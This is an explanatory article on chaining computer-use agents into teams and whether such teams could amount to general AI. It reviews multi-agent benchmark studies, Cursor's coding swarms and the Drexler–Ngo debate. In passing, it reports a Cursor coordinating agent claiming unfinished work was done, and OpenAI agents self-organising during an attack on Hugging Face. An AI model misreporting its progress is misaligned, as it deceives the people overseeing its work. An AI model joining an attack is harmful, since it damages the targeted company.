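# Chaining AI agents on computers and the web, and whether it leads to general capability

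## What it means to chain agents, and what is in dispute

Chaining AI agents means connecting several of them so that each works on the output of the one before. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Since late 2024 the large AI companies have offered agents that operate browsers and desktops, and in 2026 they began to offer them in groups. Some researchers think that such agents, if connected well enough, could together do any mental work that people do, even if no single agent could do all of it. Others think that the gains credited to chaining come from better models, or that a group of agents of any size would still lack something essential.

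### One errand, step by step

Suppose a woman asks an AI system to find her a flight to Lisbon in March and then file the expense form with her employer. The *model* is the trained network underneath. It takes in text and images and produces text, so by itself it can explain how to book a flight but cannot press a button. An ordinary program, called the *harness*, has to capture the screen, pass the picture to the model, read the reply, move the pointer and capture the screen again. Many engineers call this program "scaffolding", and the *Computer Use Survey*, a review from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses the term "firmament". A model in a harness is an agent. An agent that uses software as a person does, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, is a *computer-use agent*.

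Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the loop down compactly. At step t the computer is in a state s_t, which includes every program running on it. The agent gets only an observation o_t, perhaps a screenshot of the front window. From that and the instruction i it draws an action:

a_t ~ π( · | o_t, i )

Here π, the policy, gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks an action according to those probabilities. The model often answers in words ("click the submit button"), which the system must then convert into a position on the screen. These researchers call this step grounding. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task or reaches a step limit.

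The formula doesn't include memory, but the Lisbon errand requires it. By the time the agent reaches the expense form, the fare is no longer on the screen, so the harness has to keep earlier screenshots, or notes on them, and feed them back in. But a model can take only a limited amount of text and images into account at once, called its *context window*. Forty screenshots of airline websites fill a good deal of it, so some material has to be dropped. This limit is one of the more practical reasons for splitting a job between agents.

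The language model adds mostly background knowledge. A program can learn to press the buttons on a booking site and still buy the wrong ticket. According to ICLR Blogposts, the agent also has to understand unstated requirements, such as that it should not buy a $10,000 ticket.

### Many steps, or many agents

People use "chaining" for two different things. The first is a long run of steps by a single agent, which might search for a flight, book it and fill in a form, with each action starting from the screen the previous one left. The second, stricter sense is several agents, or several separate runs of one agent, with the output of one becoming the input of another. For example, one agent finds the flight and passes the fare and receipt to another, which fills in the form.

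An agent that stays on track for five hundred clicks makes few mistakes or repairs them, but its success does not show that chaining two agents would let them do what neither could do alone. Likewise, a chain's success does not show that its agents can handle long runs, because a well-organised group can get through a great deal of work while each member stays on task for only a few minutes.

The border between one agent and several is not sharp. In the typical design that ICLR Blogposts describe, control passes between a planner, a screen interpreter and an action chooser, which are all the same model with different prompts. An engineer could call that one agent or several. The information each part receives is a more useful test than the label. If every part works from the same full record, the design behaves much like one agent thinking in stages. If each part has its own context window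 and passes on only a summary, information can be lost at the hand-over, but each part can also work without clutter from the others.

Products now offer two arrangements of agents. In one, a *manager* divides the task, gives pieces to *subagents* and combines their results. In the other, the agents form a *team*, working at the same time and exchanging results as they go. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for the team feature in its programming agent, describes teammates that share a task list and message each other directly. For work that has to happen in sequence, the manual recommends a single session or subagents instead of a team. By that advice, a team is a poor fit for the Lisbon errand, because the form has to wait for the fare.

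### What "narrow" can mean

The strongest version of the assembly claim is that combining narrow agents can produce general capability. Whether that would be surprising depends on what "narrow" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

An agent can be narrow in its skill, its tools or its assignment. A network trained only to operate booking sites, and able to do nothing else, is narrow in skill. An agent is narrow in its tools when its harness restricts what it can do, even though the underlying model may be capable of much more. For example, Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent is allowed to read files but not change them. An agent is narrow only in its assignment when, for example, someone has told a general model to work only on the expense form.

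Product language tends to blur the difference between a specialized model and a general model given specialized instructions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes subagents as "specialized AI assistants", but a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it. Its specialization consists of its instructions, its list of permitted tools and a clean context window. The documentation says users can choose a smaller model, such as Haiku, to reduce cost. So a "security reviewer" and a "test runner" may well be the same general model with different instructions.

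If parts that were narrow in skill combined into something general, the assembly would have produced the generality, which would be a remarkable finding. If the parts were narrow only in assignment, each could already do most of what the group can do, so the group's breadth would be weak evidence that assembly produced it. Assembly could still help. A hundred equally able people can build a ship that one of them could not, because they have more hands and can catch each other's errors. But the claim that a group gains from numbers, memory and checking needs different evidence from the claim that narrow skills combine into a general one.

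### General capability and transformative AI

*General capability*, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is the ability to do any mental task that people routinely do. Some definitions add physical tasks. The definition does not require a single model to have this ability. A network of agents might have it even if no individual agent does, a possibility called *patchwork AGI*.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on effects, so a system could meet it without being general. Agents that are good only at writing software and designing experiments, but cheap enough to run by the million, might speed up technology enormously while remaining very bad at negotiating with a landlord or teaching a child to read. Conversely, a system that could do every desk job would be general, but it would change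 rather little while it cost ten times a worker's wage or needed a worker to check each result.

Price and reliability therefore matter to the second definition in a way they don't to the first. Chaining affects both, because extra agents cost money and may catch errors or add new ones.

### From practice websites to agents in teams

A March 2026 survey by Sager and colleagues, which classifies 87 agents that operate computers from written instructions, traces early research on them from Branavan and colleagues in 2009 to Humphreys and colleagues in 2022. The main method in this period was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. These agents had narrow skills, often narrower than they appeared. Many trained on artificial practice pages with unusually tidy code, and when Humphreys and colleagues removed their agent's access to the page's text, its performance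 fell by 75%. On realistic websites, agents that relied on page text mostly failed. The arrival of ChatGPT turned the field towards general language models, which already contained everyday knowledge, such as what an airline is.

The first attempt at chaining to reach a wide public came in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March, a few weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, and a similar project called BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. Fortune (2023) said BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or set up and run a content marketing business. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) explains that the software gave GPT-4 a goal, such as creating a seven-day meal plan, and asked it for a to-do list. The software then prompted GPT-4 again for each item, such as researching healthy meals,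 planning the week or writing the recipes to a file, relying on the model for everything except the loop itself.

It mostly didn't work. GPT-4 usually wrote a sensible list and sometimes finished a few items, but then it lost track of what it was doing. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting the first task instead of moving on to the second. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited context window. Understanding AI put more weight on small early mistakes, which led the model into situations unlike any in its training, where it made larger mistakes. By the end of 2023 most users had given up on both projects.

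Multi-step systems began to work in the second half of 2024. Early that year, StackBlitz had tried to build a tool that would turn a single request into a finished app, but dropped the attempt because the models wrote inaccurate code. Its developers tried a new generation of models in the middle of the year and found that they could now build the product, which became Bolt.new. This account is a chief executive's recollection and not a controlled test, but it supports the view that better models made the difference, since the idea had stayed the same. However, better models and better chaining are not fully separate explanations, because AI companies were by then putting more of their training into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole problems and gets feedback on whether it solved them. The newer models were better partly because this training had given them practice at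 the kind of work that an agent's loop demands.

Computer use became a product in the same period. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (22 October 2024) announced that the company was teaching its model general computer skills instead of building a special tool for each job. Its example, filling out a form with data from the user's computer and the web, was close to the second half of the Lisbon errand. Some early customers were using the model for tasks that took dozens of steps, occasionally hundreds. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* called the skill a significant breakthrough but acknowledged that the model still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

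OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a cycle of screenshot, written reasoning and action that continues until the model judges the task complete or needs the user, for instance to enter a password. OpenAI called the screen, mouse and keyboard a universal interface, because an agent that masters them can in principle use any software made for people. But the early version was fragile. When OpenAI had it look for a concert hall in London, it succeeded in eight tries out of ten when the prompt included exact hours and a hint to check the site's filters, and in three out of ten without them.

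By autumn 2026, the companies were selling agents that worked more like staff. OpenAI launched its "dots" on 29 September, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, according to The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. Anthropic opened a preview of a rival called Duet in October, warning that it was less suited to personal errands such as booking tickets. Perplexity, an AI search company, went furthest towards chaining with Teammates, released in November to subscribers paying $200 a month. Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks* reports that these agents can manage one another and bring in new agents when the work grows. Anthropic's team feature for programmers is still experimental and off by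 default.

A change in training also explains some of this. AutoGPT ran a model in a loop that nobody had trained it for. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching goals together. Its researcher Noam Brown described this training in interviews that Understanding AI summarised in October 2026. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and Brown said that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The results of the new training became public in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had organised themselves into teams without being told to.

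### Three questions in one

Whether chaining "leads to" general capability is really three questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to the next.

One dispute is whether chaining agents can produce general capability at all. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services is an early version of the view that it can. Evidence for this view would be a chain that completes a wide range of tasks that none of its members could complete alone, even with plenty of time and as much computing power as the whole chain. Completing tasks sooner than a single agent would not be enough.

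Chaining agents might produce general capability but still be unnecessary, if single models get there first. In September 2026 OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem in mathematics. Brown attributed less than a tenth of the success to the agents working together, and most of it to the model. This is an informed guess, because OpenAI had not paid for a run with fewer agents to compare.

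A third question is whether chaining makes transformative AI more likely or brings it sooner. This can be answered separately from the other two. Even if chaining only speeds up work that one agent would eventually have done, it could matter a great deal if that work is AI research. A chain that could do everything might matter much less if it cost too much to run or its results were unreliable.

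## How several agents carry out one computer task

Most computer-use agents work alone, on one screen and one step at a time. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) describe MACU, a system in which a manager divides a task among up to four subagents and gives each its own computer. They also ran a single agent with the same model as the subagents, so their results give a first idea of how much dividing the task helps.

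### From a request to a graph of subtasks

One test task is to plan a trip from London to Seoul. The user wants a cheap return flight leaving on 17 July and an opinion on two hotels, the Joseon and the Lotte.

The manager, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments, cannot click on anything. It receives the request and a screenshot of the desktop, then lists the subtasks and which others must finish before each one can start. This list forms a directed acyclic graph, in which each arrow runs from a subtask to one that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop, because subtasks that depended on each other could never start. For Seoul, the manager wrote three subtasks that could start at the same time: search Google Flights, read the Joseon's reviews on Booking.com, and read the Lotte's. A final step writes the answer after all the others finish.

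An ordinary program does the scheduling. If deps(v) is the set of subtasks that v waits for, then the subtasks ready to start are

R = { v : deps(v) ⊆ completed, and v has not started }

and the program launches as many of these as it has free places. Each subagent gets a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs as software and that a program can copy, freeze or delete. Inside it, the subagent goes through the usual loop of screenshot, reasoning and action. All the subagents run Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on two graphics cards. They differ only in their instructions and in the state of the machine they start from. No subagent can see what the others are doing, so the manager has to put everything into the instruction: the website, the dates, what to write down, which tabs to leave open.

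When a subagent stops, the manager looks at its final message, its last screenshots and a list of the files it created or changed. The manager can send the subagent back to do more. It also decides which files to keep, and can place them on a later subagent's machine so that, for example, one agent can make slides from another's Word document. Then it can revise the graph by adding, deleting or rewriting subtasks, or by stopping one that isn't making progress. Koh and colleagues allowed ten revisions per task.

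For the Seoul trip, Booking.com returned no results for "The Joseon Hotel Seoul", so the manager added a subtask with five other spellings, beginning with "Josun Palace Seoul", and a note that this was a famous luxury hotel in the city centre. It also added a second flight search, on Skyscanner. Finally, it combined the hotel reviews with the flight results that had come in and recommended a trip.

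The manager gave a much smaller model the list of spellings, which included Joseon and Josun, two possible ways of writing the same Korean name. Some of what looks like good coordination may therefore just be a large model supplying information that a small one lacks.

### What a later agent cannot see

Researchers call the gap between an agent's screenshot and the full state of the computer *partial observability*. The problem is worse when several agents share a task, since a later agent often cannot look again at what an earlier one saw. The search results may have changed, or the login may exist only in the browser of a machine that has since shut down. Koh and colleagues therefore treat the manager's first graph as a guess. The manager keeps the messages, files and final screenshots of finished subagents, and rewrites the instructions of later ones to include what they will need.

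When a written description would not give the next agent enough to continue a task, MACU can copy the whole machine. In one task, an agent searching for short-haired dogs on Petfinder, an adoption website, ran out of time with two filters still missing and 550 dogs in the results. The manager started a new subagent on a copy of that machine, with the search still open, and told it which filters to add.

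Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* that a program can clone a virtual machine but cannot merge two of them. It can combine text and files from any number of machines. But it can copy open tabs, half-filled forms and running programs only by copying the whole machine, so each new machine can inherit them from at most one other. If three agents have each prepared something that must stay open on the screen, the system has to keep one machine and rebuild the other two agents' work on it.

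One test task requires planning a five-day camper-van route around Iceland and leaving the interactive map, five campground pages and three attraction pages open at the end. MACU's last agent took over the machine with the campground pages. The route map, which was the hard part to reproduce, was on another machine, so the agent had to rebuild it.

Zhang and colleagues plan around this limit. In their system, the manager picks one chain of subtasks, the *spine*, whose agents use a single live machine in turn. All other subtasks are *branches*. Each branch runs on its own machine and returns a file or text, and the program then deletes the machine. In the Iceland task, the spine began with the map while other agents looked up campgrounds in parallel. The last agent took over the machine with the map still open and only added tabs. The manager sets the graph of subtasks at the start and does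 not revise it later. Results pass directly between the subtasks that need them.

Koh and colleagues seem to overestimate how much relevant information text gives agents. They contrast computer use with programming and mathematics, where they think agents can see more or less everything relevant. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, studied six ways of organising agents on 45 tasks in a command-line terminal, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role. Nothing in the terminal was hidden from these agents, but they hadn't been told what they needed to know. A judge model that read the runs rated the grouped agents as off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always because they repeated something already tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them, and the systems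 that compressed messages most did worst. New agents also started badly. In a simple chain, 35.7% of a new agent's first two steps ended in a tool error, compared with 17.6% of its later steps.

### How much the team gains

Koh and colleagues tested MACU on four sets of tasks. A team managed by Opus 4.6 beat the single agent on all four, but by very different margins.

| Test | One agent | Team, Qwen as its own manager | Team, Opus 4.6 as manager | Median minutes, one agent → Opus-managed team |
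|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (369 desktop tasks) | 43.8% | 44.9% | 48.5% | 26.6 → 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites) | 52.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 18.5 → 33.6 |
| WebTailBench-v2 (609 web tasks) | 20.8% | 23.8% | 29.5% | 39.0 → 55.2 |
| Odysseys (200 long web tasks) | 8.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 162.4 → 110.3 |

The middle column best shows the effect of teamwork, because there the manager and its subagents are all copies of the same small model, Qwen. On the first three tests, dividing the work among these copies added between 0.2 and 3 percentage points, and most of the gain came from using a better model as the manager. On Odysseys, the team did almost as well with Qwen as the manager as it did with Opus 4.6.

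Two of the four tests took longer with several agents. Many Online-Mind2Web tasks are a single lookup in which each click depends on the last, so a second agent has little to do, and the calls to the manager still take time. On WebTailBench-v2, too, the manager's replanning took more time than the parallel work saved. The biggest gains on that test were on errands that split into separate lookups, such as price comparisons, where the success rate rose from 3.7% to 33.9%.

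*Odysseys* contains many such errands, partly because of how its tasks were made. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people to label stretches of their own browsing history as tasks, and kept 696 of the 2,380 descriptions. A language model joined related ones into 90 longer tasks. The researchers wrote another 30 and had a model generate the last 80 in the same style. One of the easy tasks is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher part. A manager can easily split this task into its three parts. Joining short tasks into long ones makes a good test for a system that splits them up again, but a less good test of long jobs in which every part depends on the others.

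The grading is fairly reliable. Each task has a checklist of about six requirements. A judge model checks the agent's screenshots against each one, and the agent succeeds only if it meets them all. On 120 runs that people also graded, the judge's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that gave one overall verdict per run reached 0.51.

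Jang and colleagues tested only single agents, and gave each at most 100 steps. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 44.5%. It completed nearly all the easy tasks but only 11% of the hard ones, often because it kept researching and never wrote the requested document. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored zero on tasks with ten to thirty similar parts, such as planning a visit to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums. They got stuck in the first phase, for example collecting game dates, and never reached the flights and hotels. Jang and colleagues suggested that subagents might help with this problem.

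They report that Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% working alone. In MACU, where it directed a team of small models, the score was 34.0%. A user with access to Opus 4.6 would therefore have done better to give it the whole task, but that would have cost about $2.50 a task, compared with $0.90 in fees for the manager plus the cost of running the small model.

### One model, two baselines

The most impressive result in the MACU paper, by Koh and colleagues, is a rise from 8.5% with a single agent to 34.0% with MACU, a gain of 25.5 points. The size of that gain depends on the single agent's low score. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the same 200 tasks and measured 24.0% with a single agent and 28.5% with MACU, a gain of 4.5 points.

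Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a time limit may be part of the reason. Koh and colleagues stopped every Odysseys run after three hours, and half of their single-agent runs took longer than 162 minutes, so many probably reached the limit or came very close. (In the original tests, Opus 4.6 needed about half an hour for 100 steps.) The limit would affect a team using four machines at once much less. The single agent met 42.1% of the individual requirements in Koh and colleagues' study and 46.7% in the other, yet its rate of complete successes was almost three times as high in the other. One would expect this pattern if the agent in Koh and colleagues' study usually did a fair part of the task and then ran out of time.

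There are other signs that 8.5% is too low. Koh and colleagues had to write their own harness for the Qwen models, and report that it fell short of the scores Qwen's developers had published for the previous generation. In the original tests by Jang and colleagues, the older and much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 13.5% with half as many steps.

However, the figures from Zhang and colleagues may be somewhat high. They measured 42.0% for GPT-5.4-mini on its own, while Jang and colleagues had measured 10.5% a few months earlier with about the same number of steps. Both groups used a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, but Jang and colleagues had it mark each requirement separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues had it mark the whole checklist in one pass, which could be more lenient. A different harness or changes to the live websites might also explain some of the gap. The rerun allowed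 MACU five revisions of the graph instead of ten, so it may not have shown the system's best performance.

The evidence here doesn't establish a single cause for the disagreement about the gain. But the two groups' scores for the team, 34.0% and 28.5%, are much closer together than their scores for the single agent. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the single-agent baseline, which makes the 25.5-point gain a poor measure of what teamwork adds.

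The later study gives a better one because it tested three models of different strength under the same conditions, with Claude Opus 4.8 managing every team.

| Subagent model | One agent | MACU | Spine-Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0% | 28.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 42.0% | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.0% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With the strongest subagent, MACU did worse than a single agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the merging problem, since a capable agent builds up a lot of useful state on its machine and MACU then discards much of it. Their own design gained 12 to 22.5 points with every model.

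They also put GPT-5.4-mini in charge of other copies of itself on a sample of 45 tasks. It completed 20 alone and 25 as a team. No larger model helped, and the single agent had no handicap as obvious as repeatedly hitting a three-hour limit. The sample is small and the team could take far more steps in total, but this result is better evidence of a real gain from organisation than the larger improvement in the MACU paper.

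### Splitting, revising and working in parallel

To find out which parts of MACU matter, Koh and colleagues varied how often the manager could revise its plan on 36 OSWorld tasks. The manager was Opus 4.6, and the subagent was the even smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Without a manager, Qwen completed 9 tasks. The number rose to 10 with an initial graph that the manager could not revise, 17 with a budget of five revisions, and 21 with a budget of ten.

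So the first plan contributed almost nothing to the gain, which came from looking at what had gone wrong and trying something else. In one task, changing a document to Times New Roman, the first subagent reported that the font was not on the machine, so the manager sent a second one to install it. A revision often means another attempt, so a larger budget also allows more tries. To check the effect of these extra tries, Koh and colleagues let a single agent start over up to eight times and used the test's answer key to decide when it should stop. MACU stayed ahead until both had taken about 200 actions, after which neither improved much.

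Zhang and colleagues' system, Spine-Branch, never revises its plan, and it got better results than MACU on longer tasks. They say that MACU's manager interferes too much. In their runs with Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped so many subtasks early that 10.8% of subtasks ended within ten steps, compared with 3.5% in Spine-Branch. Both findings can be true, because the subagent in the replanning experiment was very weak and often failed, so the manager had to notice its failures. A better subagent can often notice and recover from its own failures, and a manager with a better first plan has less to correct.

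Running several agents at the same time saves time but raises the success rate only modestly. MACU succeeded on 53.3% of the easy Odysseys tasks with one subagent working at a time and on 60.4% with four. The median time fell from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, not counting the time the models spent computing. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own system, using Qwen3.7-Plus on the 45-task sample. A single agent completed 28 tasks, a series of agents working one after another on the same machine completed 32, and adding parallel branches to that series brought the total to 33.

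The pure spine is a chain in the strict sense, and it accounts for four of the five extra tasks. Its agents had the same model and the same machine as the lone agent, but each stage began with a fresh context window, a narrower instruction and a new allowance of steps. The new allowances let them take nearly three times as many actions as the lone agent. It is not clear from this experiment how much of the gain the extra actions alone would have produced.

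Splitting a task can also make the result worse. Zhang and colleagues ran their system on 65 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of long desktop tasks, that the manager had chosen to divide. The single agent scored an average of 0.22 out of 1, and the team 0.16. The team ran out of time on 21 of the tasks and was level with the single agent on the 44 it finished. The manager had been handing out trivial jobs, such as reading a short PDF, that took longer to delegate than to do. When it was told to split off only independent and substantial work, about 18% of tasks qualified. On those 19 tasks the team did a little better than the single agent, 0.17 against 0.12, but completed only one in full.

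### Identical agents and specialists

MACU's subagents are interchangeable, but many other computer-use systems give different kinds of work to different components. According to Koh and colleagues, Agent S2 (2025) updates its plan after each completed step and passes work to expert modules, and CoAct-1 (2025) assigns each part of a task to either an agent that clicks or one that writes code. Some of Agent S2's modules only find the right place on the screen, so their skills are narrow, not just their assignments. Surfer 2, built by the French company H, separates planning, acting on the screen and checking the result.

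Phone agents use the same division. Mobile-Agent-v2, a 2024 system for Android phones, has a planning agent that summarizes the history so far, a decision agent that chooses the next tap, and a reflection agent that checks the screen afterwards to see whether the tap worked. Partial observability is also a problem on a single phone, because the screen shows one app at a time and the agent may need a detail from an app it has already left. A separate memory therefore stores details from earlier screens.

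Agent S2 and CoAct-1 also run on a single machine, with one part active at a time, so they never have to merge anything but can't do two tasks at once.

The argument for identical subagents is that they are simpler and that the whole team improves whenever a better model comes out. General models have also begun to do both kinds of work that CoAct-1 divides between agents. When a subagent in MACU failed to install Spotify through the app store, the manager assigned another copy of the same model to use the command line, which worked. Jang and colleagues saw GPT-5.4, working alone, write an entire table as code and paste it into a spreadsheet instead of filling in the cells individually. But Koh and colleagues compared MACU only with single agents, not with a team of specialists, so their results don't show that identical agents are better than specialists. Price is a separate reason to mix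 models, and a strong one when a project needs hundreds of agents.

### What breaks with hundreds of agents

MACU never ran more than four subagents at once. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run hundreds of agents on a single project, and its researcher Wilson Lin has described what went wrong. Those agents wrote software instead of operating screens, which should have made things easier because code, unlike a running machine, can be merged.

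The first project, in January 2026, was a web browser built from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first design, in which all the agents had equal status. They picked their own tasks from a shared file, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it so that no two agents would claim the same job. Some agents kept the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without locking it at all. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then dropped the locks and let a change fail if someone else had altered the file in the meantime. This worked better, but still no agent was responsible for anything in particular, so they all made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts.

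Cursor responded by separating planning from doing, which also took several attempts, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A fixed plan made at the start left the other agents waiting for the slowest worker. Next, Cursor had one agent plan, assign, review and merge the work, and decide when to stop. That agent was overloaded and began to pause at random, do the work itself and report that it had finished when it had not. In the final design, a planner creates tasks but writes no code, and if its area is too large, it appoints further planners for parts of it. Each worker takes one task, has no information about the others, and sends back a note on what it did and any concerns. Cursor also removed an agent that checked all the work before it was merged, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

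The system ran for about a week and produced a web browser with over a million lines of code. It worked best when Cursor tolerated a small, steady rate of errors. When every change had to be perfect, one typo could stop the whole project while dozens of agents tried to fix it. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not replace Chrome with the new browser.

In July Cursor tried a task that is easier to grade. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, the internet or the tests used to score them. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the way agents were organised in the browser project with an improved version, using the same models and amount of time. After four hours, teams using the improved version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, while those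 using the earlier one passed between 11% and 77%.

The difference was largest with the model Grok 4.5. In two hours, the old team saved 68,000 changes to the shared code, about 70 times as many as the new team, but most of that work was wasted. The old team ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which arise when two agents have changed the same lines, and Cursor had to pause it. The new team had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Planners in the old team had also designed the same component several times without knowing of each other, and the program ended up with 54 packages, three of them for handling SQL, the database's query language. The new team settled on nine packages early and kept to them.

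Many of the fixes are rules for how agents divide decisions and edits. Planners must make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and they must not assign the same decision to two groups. When two workers make conflicting changes, a neutral third agent merges them, because workers left to resolve conflicts themselves either overwrote the other's work or gave up their own. If too many agents are editing the same file, the system closes it to further edits and has an agent split it up.

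Lin suspects that dividing agents into planners and workers helps mostly because of memory, and less because the agents work at the same time. The division keeps code from filling the planner's context window and the larger plan from filling the worker's. The results for the pure spine fit this explanation, as does the modest effect of adding parallel agents to MACU.

The division also makes the work cheaper. With GPT-5.5 in every role, rebuilding SQLite cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's own cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as the worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Every version of the new team eventually passed the whole test suite. The old and new teams used the same models, so the large difference between them must have come from how they were organised. But Lin only compared one team with another, so we can't tell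 from the experiment how far a single agent would have got with the same manual and more time.

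## The case that general capability can be assembled

The idea that a collection of AI systems could have general capability is older than the language models that Cursor and others now combine. In its original form, the systems would be much narrower than a language model.

The idea that general capability can be assembled covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that nobody needs to build a general model, because enough narrow systems, properly connected, could do every mental task that people do. The weak claim is that groups of agents will reach general capability before any single model does. The agents in such a group may already be quite general, as long as none of them can do everything.

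### Services that build services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) was the fullest early statement of the strong claim. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than an artificial mind.

A service, in this sense, is a task that a system performs for a client with limited time and resources. The client can be a person or another program. The task is bounded, but it may require broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, takes in a text, returns another and stops. It may need a good deal of knowledge about history and chemistry to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

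Larger services use smaller ones. A self-driving car has separate components for vision and planning, and a car that takes spoken directions also has components for recognising and interpreting speech. Drexler expected engineers to keep combining components in this way until the resulting systems could design spacecraft or do biomedical research.

The stock, however large, would cover only tasks that somebody had foreseen, and general capability includes coping with new ones. Drexler's solution is a service that develops new services. If a client asked for something that no existing system could do, some services would interpret the request and ask the client questions. Others would propose a design, build the system and test it, and others would monitor and upgrade it.

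General capability can be assembled from separate systems only if learning can be separated from doing. In a person, the same brain learns Portuguese and then speaks it, but a program can train a translation system without learning to translate. Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and concluded that a pool of development services could have it even if no single system in the pool did.

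The argument that such a pool of services could become complete starts from the assumption that AI will gradually automate all human tasks. Since developing AI consists of human tasks, AI will gradually automate that too. By 2019, programs were already searching for better neural network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. But anyone who doubts that narrow systems can take over every human task will not accept the starting assumption. The argument therefore describes how a complete set of services might come about, but gives little reason to think that it will.

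### Why not build one agent?

One objection is that people will build unified agents anyway because they are more useful. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a version of this argument against proposals for AI that only answers questions and leaves every action to a person. Part of the argument is that if a person takes up a fraction p of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/p times faster. For example, a trading system that spends half its time waiting for human approval can at most double its speed. A competitor who removes the person doesn't have this limit.

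Gwern also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than systems that can only answer. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to work on each problem and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one that can't make those choices. And an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a system that can only answer.

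But Drexler's services are allowed to act, and some of them are agents. If a booking agent passes its receipt directly to an expense agent, no person slows the process down, and Gwern's argument doesn't require the two to be a single agent. The argument is stronger against Drexler's expectation that people will keep strategic decisions for themselves. Drexler answers that speed matters less in strategy and mistakes do more harm, so executives can take the time to compare the options that AI systems offer them.

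The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the services model with Drexler over several months, objected to the idea of assembling general capability from separate services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo argued that many complex tasks don't divide well. Writing the comments, for example, required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on wide background knowledge and kept changing as Ngo wrote, so it was hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo allowed that a general AI might have parts, as the brain does, but doubted that people could specify or even understand what each part does and how the parts connect. Training a whole system at once had already beaten hand-designed divisions on simpler tasks.

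Ngo also pointed out that people use largely the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need to plan and understand language, it is more efficient to build those abilities once and share them. It would be even more efficient if the shared system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining, but then it would be a general system rather than a service.

A manager has to decide which services to combine for a task nobody has seen before. Ngo thought this would take broad knowledge of the world and long-term planning, so the manager would need the generality that Drexler had spread across the services. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the manager into bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about how much performance is lost by dividing.

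The MACU experiments provide little evidence on this. On the long web tasks, Qwen was almost as good a manager as Opus 4.6, so a manager doesn't have to be more capable than its workers. But Qwen is a general language model, so the experiments don't show whether a group of narrow programs could have managed the workers.

Drexler disputed the claim that unified agents are more useful, arguing that an agent that can do everything must contain the equivalent of all the services and of the machinery for coordinating them and developing new ones. Calling it one agent only hides this complexity, and engineers would have the extra work of fitting everything into a single system. Once the services existed, they could already do whatever the agent could, so there would be little reason to build it. Drexler still thought people probably would, unless something actively prevented them, because many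 want to, but he expected general services to come first.

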